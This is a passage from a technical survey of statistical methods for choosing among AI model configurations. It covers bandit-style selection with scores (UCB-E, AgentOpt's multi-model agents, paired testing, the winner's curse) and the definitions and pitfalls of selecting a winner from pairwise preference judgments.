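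Qin proposed the more modest test of whether any other procedure does at least as well as equal sampling on every problem. According to Goldberger, Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that no procedure improves on equal sampling on every problem when there are two candidates with binary scores. In 2025, Imbens and colleagues constructed an elimination procedure that does improve on equal sampling on every problem with three or more candidates whose scores are normally distributed with equal variances.

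## Choosing among AI configurations that can be scored

When a developer can score an assistant's answers, choosing a configuration is close to the textbook selection problem, where each scored run on a task is one sample. The score may come from comparing the answer with a reference, running tests on generated code, or having a model grade the answer.

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) were early to apply best-arm identification to this problem, in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*. Their test cases included a comparison of 205 prompts for one small model on 784 school mathematics problems. They report finding the top configuration with 5 to 15 percent of the usual resources.

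They adapted a fixed-budget procedure called UCB-E, which Audibert and colleagues had proposed for bandits. UCB-E gives each configuration an index,

average score so far + √(a/n),

where n is the number of runs it has had. The procedure repeatedly takes the configuration with the highest index and runs it on a random task that it has not yet seen. When the budget runs out, it selects the highest average. The second term is large for configurations with few runs, so a poor start doesn't rule one out at once. The constant a determines how much weight that term gets.

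### The 81 combinations in AgentOpt

Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, apply UCB-E and other search methods to agents in which several models work together. AgentOpt is a Python package that searches for the best assignment of models to roles in an agent. The developer supplies the agent, a list of models for each role and a set of tasks with a scoring function.

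Hua and colleagues got their most striking result on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. The agent had a planner, which could pass the question to a solver that could use search tools. Nine models were available for each role, which gave 81 combinations. They ran all 81 on 199 questions, about 16,000 runs in total, to compare each search method's choice with the best combination on those questions.

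The best pair was Ministral 3 8B, one of the cheapest models, as planner and Claude Opus 4.6 as solver, with a score of 74.27 percent. Opus was the strongest of the nine models on its own, but using it in both roles scored only 31.71 percent. As planner, Opus tended to answer from memory instead of handing the question to the solver, so the agent never searched. The logs show that the solver never ran in seven of the nine combinations with Opus as planner, and all nine scored about 32 percent. A developer who picked the best model for each role separately would have missed the best pair, so each candidate has to be a whole configuration.

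The size of the effect depends on the details of the agent. DAPLab's *Why Your Agent Needs a Model Combo Optimizer* (2026), a post from a Columbia University lab involved in the project, had described the same failure a month earlier but reported a score of about 73 percent for Opus in both roles. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the case for testing whole configurations, but the 43-point gap shouldn't be read as a general fact about Opus as a planner.

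The next table shows how several search methods did on HotpotQA, averaged over 50 repetitions. The last column is the full 199-question score of the combination each method chose.

| Method | Runs | Cost | Average score of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 16,200 | $51.90 | 74.27% |
| UCB-E, half of all runs | 8,100 | $23.18 | 74.27% |
| UCB-E, a fifth of all runs | 3,200 | $12.49 | 73.54% |
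| Arm Elimination | 4,300 | $16.92 | 73.19% |
| Random search | 4,200 | $13.37 | 72.25% |
| Epsilon-LUCB | 500 | $1.75 | 69.71% |
| UCB-E, a tenth of all runs | 1,600 | $5.18 | 69.54% |

Arm Elimination uses the confidence-interval elimination described earlier, but runs it in growing batches. Epsilon-LUCB compares the leader with its strongest challenger and stops when their intervals show that the leader is close enough to the best.

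UCB-E did better than Arm Elimination here with fewer runs, but only by a third of a percentage point. On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems with its own 81 combinations, Arm Elimination chose slightly better combinations than UCB-E (98.83 percent against 98.37) but cost about 50 percent more.

These averages measure expected opportunity cost, not the probability of correct selection, and a method can do well on the first and poorly on the second. Random search fully tested about 21 of the 81 combinations, so it had only about a 26 percent chance of trying the best one. It still lost just two points on average, because several combinations were almost as good.

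### Whether the software keeps the guarantees

DAPLab's post says that AgentOpt's search methods find the right combination "with statistical guarantees". The algorithms these methods are named after do have guarantees, but each guarantee depends on conditions that the software doesn't enforce.

For UCB-E, Zhou and colleagues state a bound on the error probability with m configurations and T runs:

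e(T) ≤ 2Tm × exp(−(T − m)/(18H)),

where H is again the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior candidates. It applies only if a equals 25(T − m)/(36H), and the developer can't calculate that without knowing the gaps. AgentOpt takes a as a setting. The bound would be of little use anyway. Zhou and colleagues list H for their six test problems, and on every one the bound is above 1 even if T covers every configuration and every task. On the easiest, with 154 models and 805 tasks, it comes to about 31,000.

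Arm Elimination resembles a fixed-confidence procedure, so it should take a delta as input, but the published pseudocode doesn't include one. An early version of AgentOpt's *Selection Algorithms* documentation lists a "confidence" setting with a default of 1.0, which can't be the probability of a correct choice.

The number of runs also suggests that the intervals are too narrow for a guarantee. By default, the first batch is a tenth of the tasks, or 19 questions on HotpotQA, and the tasks would run out after four rounds. For Hoeffding intervals to hold for all 81 combinations over four rounds, with a total error probability of 5 percent, they must extend about 50 points either side of each average after 19 questions. Intervals that wide practically always overlap, so every combination would go on to the second batch of 38 questions, and the total would pass 4,600 runs. Arm Elimination finished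 with about 4,300 on average. If the experiments used the default batches, it must have dropped many combinations after the first batch on much weaker evidence than the guarantee requires.

Epsilon-LUCB stopped after about six runs per combination. Its default tolerance is 0.01, and no other combination on HotpotQA scores that close to the best. Its choices scored 4.6 points below the best on average, which implies an error rate of nearly one in ten even if every wrong choice was the worst of the 81 combinations. Most wrong choices lower the score by much less than that, so the true error rate was probably far higher. The example on AgentOpt's package page sets the tolerance to 0.5, which for pass-or-fail scores would accept a configuration that fails 50 more tasks per hundred than the best one.

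UCB-E and Arm Elimination found good combinations on these benchmarks with few evaluations. But they do not give an error probability for the combination they recommend, so a developer who needs one has to get it from a separate test.

### Saving labels instead of runs

Writing reference answers sometimes takes more work than running the models. A hospital that wants a model to summarize its own records can generate thousands of summaries overnight, but a doctor has to write the reference summaries. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case called Select-LLM.

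Select-LLM first runs every model on every query. It then chooses which query to send to a human for a reference answer, or label. A label can't distinguish between models that gave the same answer, so the method chooses the query with the most disagreement among the models most likely to be best. After each label, it updates its probability that each model is the best.

They tested it on 23 datasets, including ones for mathematics, translation and summarization, with 156 models in all. It needed fewer labels than the strongest competing method on every dataset, with savings of up to 81.8 percent. The tests used stored outputs, and the savings count only labels. A developer whose main expense is running the models would save nothing, because every model still has to answer every query.

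Select-LLM has a fixed budget of labels and offers no bound on the error probability. The labeled queries are also unusually contentious, so a model's average score on them is not an estimate of its average over all queries. To estimate that average, a developer also needs labels on a random sample.

### Running every configuration on the same tasks

The earlier calculations assumed that A and B each get their own random tasks. In practice, developers usually run all configurations on the same ones. Hard tasks then tend to pull down both scores together, and that shared variation cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other:

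Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Suppose that A and B still have success rates of 0.80 and 0.75, and that 100 shared tasks divide as follows on average:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 69 | 11 |
| A fails | 6 | 14 |

The covariance is 0.69 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.09. The variance per task falls from 0.3475 with separate tasks to 0.1675 with shared tasks, so the developer needs about half as many tasks for the same precision. With 100 tasks, the chance of picking B falls from about 20 to 11 percent. Only the 17 tasks on which the configurations disagree help show which is better.

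Real models behave much like this example. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the usual formula for separate tasks requires a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as a paired test needs. Users can also easily overcorrect and run too few tasks. For success rates of 0.65 and 0.60 and a correlation of 0.30 between the two models' scores, a paired test needs 1,028 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent level. Multiplying the output of three of five common formulas and calculators by one minus the correlation gives 515, because that output allows for the variance of only one model.

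A procedure benefits from pairing only if it uses the differences between configurations. Kim and Nelson's elimination procedure does, since it estimates the variance of the difference for each pair. The betting test described earlier does too. It took about 1,140 rounds to reach $60 with separate tasks, but takes about 550 with the shared tasks above and a suitably larger stake. UCB-E and Arm Elimination use each configuration's own average and interval, so they gain little from pairing. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer bandit method, SySRs, that uses paired comparisons to find the best model.

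### Best on the test set and best on future tasks

Textbook procedures assume an unlimited supply of samples, but a developer may have only 200 tasks. If each configuration always gets the same score on the same task, running every configuration on all 200 tasks shows for certain which is best on those tasks. Partial results are also more precise than the usual formulas imply. After a configuration has been run on 150 of the 200 tasks, chosen at random, the standard error of its estimated score on the full set is half what the formula for unlimited samples gives, because only 50 results are still unknown.

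Zhou and colleagues define the best configuration as the one with the highest average over the given examples, and AgentOpt's comparisons with exhaustive search use the same definition. Most developers care about the broader question of how the configurations will do on tasks that users have not sent yet. For that question, the 200 tasks are a sample, so filling in the table doesn't remove the sampling error.

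On HotpotQA, the second-best combination scored 73.25 percent, about one point below the best, which is a difference of about two answers out of 199. If the two combinations' scores have a correlation of 0.5, one point is about a third of the standard error of the difference. Exhaustive search therefore shows which of the two did better on these 199 questions but gives almost no evidence about which would do better on new ones.

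Larger test sets don't always solve the problem. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten. The number rose to six after accounting for models doing consistently better in some of the test's 14 subjects than in others. A developer with 500 tasks drawn from ten customers has the same difficulty. If the aim is to serve new customers, the number of customers may matter more than the number of tasks.

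The best check is to test on queries not used in the search. Xie and colleagues, whose team overlaps with AgentOpt's, did this for a method that recommends a range of trade-offs between quality and cost. The method tries to find the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations for which no other combination is at least as good on both measures and better on one. On held-out queries from two tasks, the recommended combinations offered trade-offs almost as good as the whole frontier, but they included only two thirds of its members on average.

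### Unequal costs, batches and repeated runs

A budget in runs can differ greatly from a budget in dollars. On BFCL, a benchmark in which a model has to call software functions over several turns, Opus and Qwen3 Next 80B both scored 70 percent, but 200 tasks cost $60.13 with Opus and $1.90 with Qwen3 Next 80B. When Hua and colleagues gave UCB-E half of the possible runs, those runs cost $73.10, compared with $84.80 for all of them. UCB-E had concentrated on the strong models, as intended, and one of those was by far the most expensive.

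If the developer runs two equally noisy configurations on separate tasks, the comparison is most precise for a given budget when each configuration's number of runs is proportional to one over the square root of its cost per run. Opus would then get less than a fifth as many runs as Qwen3 Next. But if the scores have a correlation of 0.5, running both configurations on the same tasks reaches the same precision for about a quarter less money, even though it requires equal numbers of runs.

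*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) proposes a procedure that weighs the possible benefit of further runs against their price, an approach similar to the economics of selection. It doesn't require setting a budget in advance, which the paper notes can be hard.

Evaluation takes time as well as money. At four seconds each, 3,200 runs take about three and a half hours in sequence, or 11 minutes if 20 run at a time. Elimination procedures adapt easily to parallel runs because each round is already a batch. An anytime-valid test also remains valid if the developer checks it only after every 50 tasks. The main drawback is that it may run up to 49 tasks longer than necessary. The developer should wait for the whole batch to finish, because the runs that finish early are often those on easy tasks, and averaging only those runs can favor whichever configuration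 is slower on hard tasks.

Most configurations are also somewhat random and may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose that A always passes 60 percent of tasks and passes each of the others half of the time. Its success rate is 0.80, but its score on a fixed set of 200 tasks still has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points across complete runs. Running every task in the test set doesn't remove this noise, though repeating the runs reduces it. If more tasks are available, running new ones reduces the variance of the estimated success rate more than repeating old ones. For A, that variance is 0.0004 with 400 tasks run once and 0.00055 with 200 tasks run twice.

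AgentOpt stores responses by default and reuses them whenever a configuration makes an identical call. This saves money when combinations share a planner, but a repeated run may return the stored answer and make the configuration look perfectly consistent. A developer who wants to measure run-to-run variation has to turn the storage off.

### More configurations than runs

The largest problem that Xie and colleagues studied had 1,681 configurations. A developer with a budget of 1,000 runs can't test each of them even once, and UCB-E would use every run on a configuration it hadn't yet tested.

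A developer can settle for a good configuration instead of the best one and test only a random subset. If 59 configurations are drawn at random from a very large set, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one is in the top 5 percent. This holds for any distribution of scores, but the developer must still identify the good one, and the top 5 percent may not be much better than the rest.

The alternative is to assume that the scores have some structure and use it to predict the results of untested configurations. Zhou and colleagues' second method, UCB-E-LRF, assumes that a few underlying factors explain most of the table of scores, so that a model's results on some tasks predict its results on others. They found that it worked best when the top configurations were close together. Hua and colleagues found the opposite on HotpotQA, where UCB-E-LRF chose combinations scoring 65.29 percent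 on average, compared with 73.54 percent for plain UCB-E with the same number of runs. They also asked a language model to propose the best combinations from descriptions of the models. Its suggestions averaged 34.13 percent, presumably because the descriptions give no reason to expect Opus to be a bad planner.

A procedure can use predictions and keep its guarantee if it corrects for their errors. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) describes one such procedure, PULSE, which reached the same accuracy as UCB-E with fewer runs in every setting tested.

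Large sets of configurations also contain many near-ties. For example, a slight change in the temperature setting may not noticeably change the score. *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) reports so many tied or nearly tied averages in its full datasets that it tested exact identification on a subset of 14 configurations. A tolerance therefore makes sense here too.

### Why the winner's score is too high

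Suppose a developer tests 20 configurations, each on its own 200 tasks, and all have a true success rate of 0.75. The observed scores will have a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and the highest will be about 81 percent on average. The developer may announce an 81 percent success rate and then see 75 percent in use. The top score tends to overstate the true rate because choosing the highest score favors lucky configurations as well as good ones. Real differences between the configurations reduce this bias but seldom remove it.

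Adaptive sampling makes the bias in the chosen configuration's average score harder to correct. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, distinguish the effects of the sampling, stopping and selection rules. When every configuration gets the same number of runs, fixed in advance, choosing the one with the highest average biases its estimate upward. Stopping when a score crosses an upper limit also pushes the estimate up. But procedures that give more runs to configurations that are scoring well, such as UCB-E, push each configuration's average down, because one with an unlucky start gets few further runs to correct its score, while one with a lucky start gets many. The direction of the overall bias therefore depends on the procedure, so the developer can't correct it by subtracting a standard amount.

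Running every question in the test set doesn't help either. The winning combination's HotpotQA score of 74.27 percent is exact for those 199 questions, but it is the highest of 81 scores, so it probably overestimates the score on new questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for this effect, known as the winner's curse. Running the chosen configuration on fresh tasks is simpler and gives an estimate with no selection bias. With 400 tasks, the standard error for a success rate of 0.80 is two percentage points.

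The fresh tasks stop being fresh if the developer uses them to choose again. If the result is disappointing and the developer tries the runner-up on the same tasks, and then a third configuration, those tasks have become part of the search.

### Matching the guarantee to the decision

A fixed budget suits prototyping, when the developer has an afternoon or $50 to spend, will change the configuration again next week, and loses little by choosing the second best. With 16 configurations and 3,200 runs, for instance, Sequential Halving on shared tasks leaves two finalists, each scored on the same 750 tasks. If their results disagree as often as those of A and B, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, and choosing the higher scorer loses at most about a quarter of a point on average, whatever the true gap. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026),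 a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, points out that fixed-budget methods redistribute a budget and don't reduce it. Any savings come from choosing a smaller budget.

Fixed confidence is the right choice when replacing a system that people already rely on, because the two possible mistakes are no longer equally serious. Keeping a slightly worse system changes nothing, while switching to a worse one harms users who were content. The developer can first use a small fixed-budget search to choose one challenger, then run it and the current system side by side on fresh tasks. Because this tests a single claim, the bet has to reach only $20 for an error probability of 5 percent. If the challenger succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and the current system on 75 percent, with disagreements as in the table above, the test takes about 400 tasks.

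If the two systems are nearly equal, the test could go on indefinitely. The developer can cap it at, say, 1,000 tasks and report "no decision" if the bet has not reached $20. The cap can't raise the chance of wrongly approving the challenger, because it only removes opportunities to approve it, but it does reduce the chance of approving a better one. With the same stake, the capped test leads to approval about 94 percent of the time when the challenger's true lead is five points, but only about 13 percent of the time when it is one point. "No decision" therefore doesn't show that the systems are equal, and the developer should decide beforehand what to do in that case, which is usually to keep the current system.

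A much cheaper challenger can be worth switching to as long as it isn't much worse than the current system. On BFCL, for example, Qwen3 Next costs about a thirtieth as much as Opus. The developer can choose a tolerance, such as two percentage points, and bet against the hypothesis that Qwen3 Next trails Opus by more than that. A result in Qwen3 Next's favor then justifies the switch even if the two systems perform equally well.

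TensorZero's *Bandits in your LLM Gateway* describes the use of fixed-confidence selection to compare variants of an application in commercial software that sits between the application and the models it calls. Users can set a tolerance, but the default is zero, which means the experiment must identify the exact best variant. A tie between two prompts could therefore keep it running indefinitely.

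## What "best" means when only preferences are observed

With scores, the best candidate has the highest true mean, but preferences don't give each candidate a mean. Instead, a preference matrix gives the probability p(i,j) that a judge prefers candidate i's output to candidate j's. The two entries for a pair, p(i,j) and p(j,i), add up to one. If the judge can declare a tie, each candidate can receive half a win, as Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2018) explain in their survey of selection from preferences, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*.

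A developer who knew every entry in the matrix exactly would still need a rule for choosing a winner. Li and colleagues choose the highest average probability of winning as their rule before they define PCS, and they note that other rules are possible. For the same procedure and the same matrix, PCS can be close to 1 under one rule and close to 0 under another.

### Four kinds of winner

Candidate i beats candidate j if p(i,j) is above one half. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other candidates, and several candidates can share that title. The Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is the average

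b(i) = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ p(i,j), summed over the other candidates j.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) proposed another definition in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. A von Neumann winner is a lottery that picks candidate i with probability w(i), with the probabilities chosen so that

Σ w(i) p(i,j) ≥ 1/2 for every candidate j,

where p(j,j) counts as one half. No single candidate has a better than even chance against the lottery. Such a lottery always exists, because the preference matrix describes a symmetric game between two players and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each player a strategy that at least breaks even.

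With two candidates, all four definitions select the one the judge prefers more than half the time. They can disagree when there are three or more.

### A Condorcet winner with a low Borda score

Suppose a judge compares three new configurations, unrelated to the earlier success rates, with these probabilities of winning:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Candidates beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
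| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.90 | 0.695 | 1 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.10 | – | 0.295 | 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner, so it is also the only Copeland winner, and the von Neumann lottery always selects it. But B has the highest Borda score by a wide margin because it beats C so often. Bengs and colleagues give a nearly identical example, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 1, in which a ranking method related to Google's PageRank also ranks B first.

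A procedure that nearly always returns A therefore has a PCS near 1 if "best" means the Condorcet winner and near 0 if it means the Borda winner. The cost of a mistake differs too. Choosing A when the Borda score matters gives up 18.5 percentage points of average win probability, while choosing B when the Condorcet winner matters means releasing a configuration that loses to A 51 percent of the time. (The Condorcet winner is also far more expensive to find here, since A needs about 6,800 comparisons with B to have a 95 percent chance of leading.)

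If the developer removes C, the Borda scores become 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, and the Borda choice switches from B to A, even though neither has changed. A Borda score is an average over a particular set of opponents, so the presence of a candidate with no chance of winning can change which of two good ones wins. If an elimination procedure drops C and then scores the survivors only against each other, its target changes from the Borda winner of the original set to the Borda winner among the survivors.

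The developer's plans can help determine which definition to use. The average over the tested opponents is meaningful if users will compare the released assistant with a similar range of products. If the new configuration will replace an existing one, the comparison between those two matters more than how either does against C.

### A cycle with no Condorcet winner

Now suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. No candidate beats both others, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each candidate has a Borda score of 0.5 and beats one other, so all three tie under the Borda and Copeland definitions. The von Neumann lottery picks each with probability one third.

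PCS is of little use for this matrix. Under the Borda or Copeland definition, every choice is correct, so PCS is 100 percent however the developer chooses. Under the Condorcet definition, no choice is correct, because whichever configuration the developer releases, there is another that the judge prefers to it 60 percent of the time.

Consistent judges can produce this matrix. As Dudík and colleagues note, the preferences of a population can form a cycle even if each person's preferences do not. Suppose that a third of users rank the configurations A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users rank A above B. If each user reports their real preference 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise, A beats B with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

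A single judge with a perfectly sensible standard can also produce a cycle. Suppose that every output has a quality score, that the judge always prefers the higher score, and that each configuration is equally likely to produce any of three scores:

| Configuration | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. Mathematicians call this pattern nontransitive dice. A developer who could see the scores would consider the three tied.

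Bengs and colleagues describe cycles as common in practice, and a Condorcet winner becomes less likely to exist as the number of candidates grows. Dudík and colleagues tested this with subsets of 136 methods for ranking search results, using simulated users who were looking for general information on a topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. Li and colleagues use an extreme case in their test problems, drawing each win probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With ten candidates, only about 2 percent of such problems have a Condorcet winner. Results among real candidates are usually less random, since a poor candidate tends to lose to most of the others.

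### Duplicates and disagreements

Developers often test configurations that are almost identical, such as two versions of a prompt that differ by a comma. Suppose a developer adds an exact copy of A to the cycle. C now beats both A and its copy, so C becomes the only Copeland winner. C also becomes the Borda winner, because its score rises to 0.533 while A stays at 0.5 and B falls to 0.467. The von Neumann lottery still gives B and C one third each, and A and its copy share the remaining third.

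The von Neumann winner can be a lottery over several configurations. A developer could run the lottery by assigning each conversation to a configuration at random, but usually wants to release and maintain only one. The lottery can also exclude a candidate that wins under the other definitions. Dudík and colleagues construct a matrix of five candidates in which the fourth is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, but the von Neumann lottery divides its probability equally among the first three. The fourth candidate beats three of the others but loses to the first in 75 percent of comparisons.

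Such conflicts were rare in their search data. In over 99.9 percent of the matrices they sampled, the lottery included at least one Copeland winner. It usually involved one candidate or three, and never more than five in over a million matrices. Those figures don't cover the Borda winner, which can differ from the others even when a Condorcet winner exists.

### Assumptions that restore a single order

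Many procedures avoid choosing a definition by assuming some structure in the preference matrix. The mildest common assumption is weak stochastic transitivity, under which p(i,k) is at least one half whenever p(i,j) and p(j,k) both are. Equivalently, some ranking of the candidates agrees with every pairwise preference. If there are no exact ties, the top candidate in that ranking is the Condorcet winner.

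Strong stochastic transitivity adds a condition on the size of the preferences. If p(i,j) and p(j,k) are both at least one half, then

p(i,k) ≥ max(p(i,j), p(j,k)).

A higher-ranked candidate must then do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every common opponent. The Condorcet winner therefore also has the highest Borda score, and removing any other candidate can't change that.

The Bradley–Terry model goes further and gives each candidate i a positive strength γ(i), with

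p(i,j) = γ(i) / (γ(i) + γ(j)).

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Odds multiply in this model, so if the odds of A beating B are 2 to 1 and the odds of B beating C are 3 to 1, the odds of A beating C are 6 to 1. Ranking the candidates by strength gives the same order as ranking them by the model's Borda scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that this holds whenever the win probability rises strictly with the difference in strength. The two rankings can differ in the paper's looser model, where the probability may stay level as the difference grows, so the paper recommends ranking by Borda score there.

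Each assumption restricts p(A,C) once p(A,B) and p(B,C) are known:

| Assumption | Required p(A,C) in the first example | Required p(A,C) in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.50 | at least 0.50 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.90 | at least 0.60 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.904 | 0.692 |
| True value | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All three assumptions exclude the cycle. Weak transitivity allows the first example, but the other two exclude it.

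In return, the developer has fewer quantities to estimate. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that, for k candidates, the model reduces the number of free quantities from k(k − 1)/2 to k − 1, or from 4,950 to 99 for 100 candidates. The developer can also compare candidates A and B indirectly, through their results against C.

Some researchers assume an order without assuming a full model. *Learning to Select and Rank from Choice-Based Feedback* (Yang and Feng, 2024) studies customers who choose from a displayed set of products. It assumes that one true ranking exists and that the probability of choosing a product is at most a known fraction of the probability of choosing any higher-ranked product in the set. If the fraction is 0.9, customers choosing between two products must pick the better one at least 52.6 percent of the time. The assumption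 therefore excludes cycles and, much like an indifference zone, near-ties.

### What a wrong assumption costs

A developer who relies on weak transitivity might run a knockout that compares two configurations first, then compares the winner with the third. With the cycle above, and enough comparisons to decide each round correctly, the configuration left out of the first round always wins, so the schedule determines the choice.

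Under strong transitivity, if B beats C in 90 percent of comparisons and A beats C in only 51 percent, then B must rank above A, and the developer can drop A without comparing it with B. Strong transitivity does not hold in the first example, and dropping A there would eliminate the Condorcet winner. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, discuss a related consequence of strong transitivity, that the Condorcet winner is every other candidate's strongest opponent. They consider this condition quite strong and note that it can fail even when the candidates have a complete order. It fails in the first example because C's strongest opponent is B, while the Condorcet winner is A.

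Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the first example also gives a misleading answer. If the developer compares every pair equally often, the model ranks by total wins, so B comes first. With plenty of data, the model estimates that B beats A 63 percent of the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. More comparisons in the same proportions don't correct this. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that such estimates converge to the closest approximation the model can represent, and that the distortion is worst for win-or-lose outcomes.

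The closest approximation also depends on how often the developer tests each pair. If a procedure compares A and B, which are closely matched, more than about 20 times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted order reverses and A comes first. An adaptive procedure could therefore change its result just by changing how often it samples each pair.

One solution is to define the score so that it doesn't depend on the sampling. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) takes the true log-odds for every pair and finds the scores whose differences come closest to them, with equal weight on each pair. These scores exist whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true. In the first example, they always put B first. But they still imply that B beats A about 67 percent of the time, so they are better read as a summary of the whole matrix than as a forecast for one pair.

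In the cycle, if every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three configurations the same strength and predicts a 50 percent win rate for every pair. A developer who looked only at the fitted strengths would see a tie and miss the 60 percent preferences. Comparing the fitted probabilities with the observed win rates would reveal the problem. Fang and colleagues also cite formal tests of strong transitivity.

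### What a preference leaves out

Even a matrix with a perfectly consistent order says nothing about how much better one output is than another. Suppose that outputs have a true quality between 0 and 100, and that the judge always prefers the better one and tosses a coin if they are equal. A new configuration could differ from the current one in any of these ways:

| Change from the current configuration | Win rate | Average change in quality |
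|---|---|---|
| 1 point better on 55% of tasks, 1 point worse on 45% | 55% | +0.1 |
| 50 points better on 10% of tasks, equal on the rest | 55% | +5 |
| 1 point better on 55% of tasks, 20 points worse on 45% | 55% | −8.45 |
| 1 point better on every task | 100% | +1 |

The first three rows produce the same preference data, so no amount of binary feedback can distinguish them. In the third row, the judge usually prefers a configuration that is much worse on average.

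An indifference zone in win probability therefore differs from one in quality. Bengs and colleagues describe a candidate as nearly optimal if its probability of beating the best candidate is close enough to one half, because the data contain no numerical rewards to compare instead. If the developer ignores win-probability gaps smaller than 0.06, the second configuration counts as equivalent to the current one and the fourth as a decisive improvement, even though the second improves average quality five times as much as the fourth does. Expected opportunity cost has the same limitation when it measures lost win probability.

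### When ignoring the margin helps

One remedy is to ask judges how strongly they prefer an output. If one user strongly prefers A and another slightly prefers B, binary feedback shows a tie, while graded feedback favors A. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) begins with a similar example but proves that discarding the grades can make the final ranking more accurate.

In their model, each candidate has one true score, and the judge reports a winner and a margin from 1 to K. The difference between the true scores affects which candidate wins but, given the winner, doesn't affect the distribution of the margin. A large margin is therefore no better evidence than a small one, and adding up the margins only adds noise.

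For two closely matched candidates, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy rises by a factor of about

1 + Var(X) / E[X]²

if the developer adds up margins instead of counting wins, where X is the size of the margin. In two of Xu and colleagues' simulation settings, both with four levels, this works out at 22 and 28 percent more comparisons. The advantage of binary feedback is greater when margins are noisier, meaning that they vary more relative to their average.

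The theorem applies when the developer ranks candidates by counting wins or adding up margins, the judge never declares a tie, and there are enough comparisons. In the simulations, graded feedback could do better than binary feedback with small samples. Much of that advantage arises because the simulations count tied totals as errors, and win totals tie more often than sums of margins do. After 50 comparisons with a true win probability of 0.525, the two candidates have equal wins about 11 percent of the time. If a coin toss settled those ties, binary feedback would be slightly ahead at that sample size.

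Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on film ratings. For each pair of films, they used 70 percent of the viewers' comparisons to decide which film was better and checked the decision against the remaining 30 percent. Counting wins predicted the held-out preferences more accurately than adding up rating differences. But they measured accuracy by the share of viewers whose preferred film the method predicted, which suits counting wins, so the test doesn't show which method better identifies the film with the higher average rating.

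The theorem also does not cover the configuration that is 50 points better on a tenth of tasks. Its large margins all occur when it wins, whereas the model requires wins and losses to have the same distribution of margins. A developer can check whether this condition holds by first collecting graded preferences on a small sample. If one configuration wins by large margins and loses by small ones, the grades contain information about quality that a count of wins would discard.

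## Fixed-budget selection from preferences

A developer with 20 configurations and a budget of 20,000 judgments has to divide the judgments among 190 pairs. Fixed-budget procedures for scores divide samples among candidates, and most need changes to work with pairs. Li and colleagues explain where the standard formulas fail and propose two simple rules that avoid them. They aim to find the Borda winner, the candidate with the highest average probability of being preferred to the others. They do not assume transitivity, so the preference matrix may contain cycles.

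### A sample that informs two candidates

A test of A's success rate says nothing about B's. But when a judge prefers A to B, A's estimated Borda score rises and B's falls by the same amount. The estimated difference between the Borda scores of candidates i and j is

(1/(k − 1)) × [2p̂(i,j) − 1 + Σ (p̂(i,l) − p̂(j,l))], summed over the other candidates l,

where p̂ is an observed win rate. The direct pair has double weight because it affects both scores. With ten candidates, though, it is only one of 17 pairs that affect the difference.

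In the earlier example, A beats B and C with probability 0.51 each, and B beats C with probability 0.90, which makes B the Borda winner. By the normal approximation, the most efficient way to find B is to spend about 56 percent of the comparisons on A against B, 17 percent on B against C, and 28 percent on A against C, even though that last pair doesn't include B. This division needs about a fifth fewer comparisons than an equal one. Comparing only A with B would give the wrong answer, because A wins 51 percent of those comparisons.

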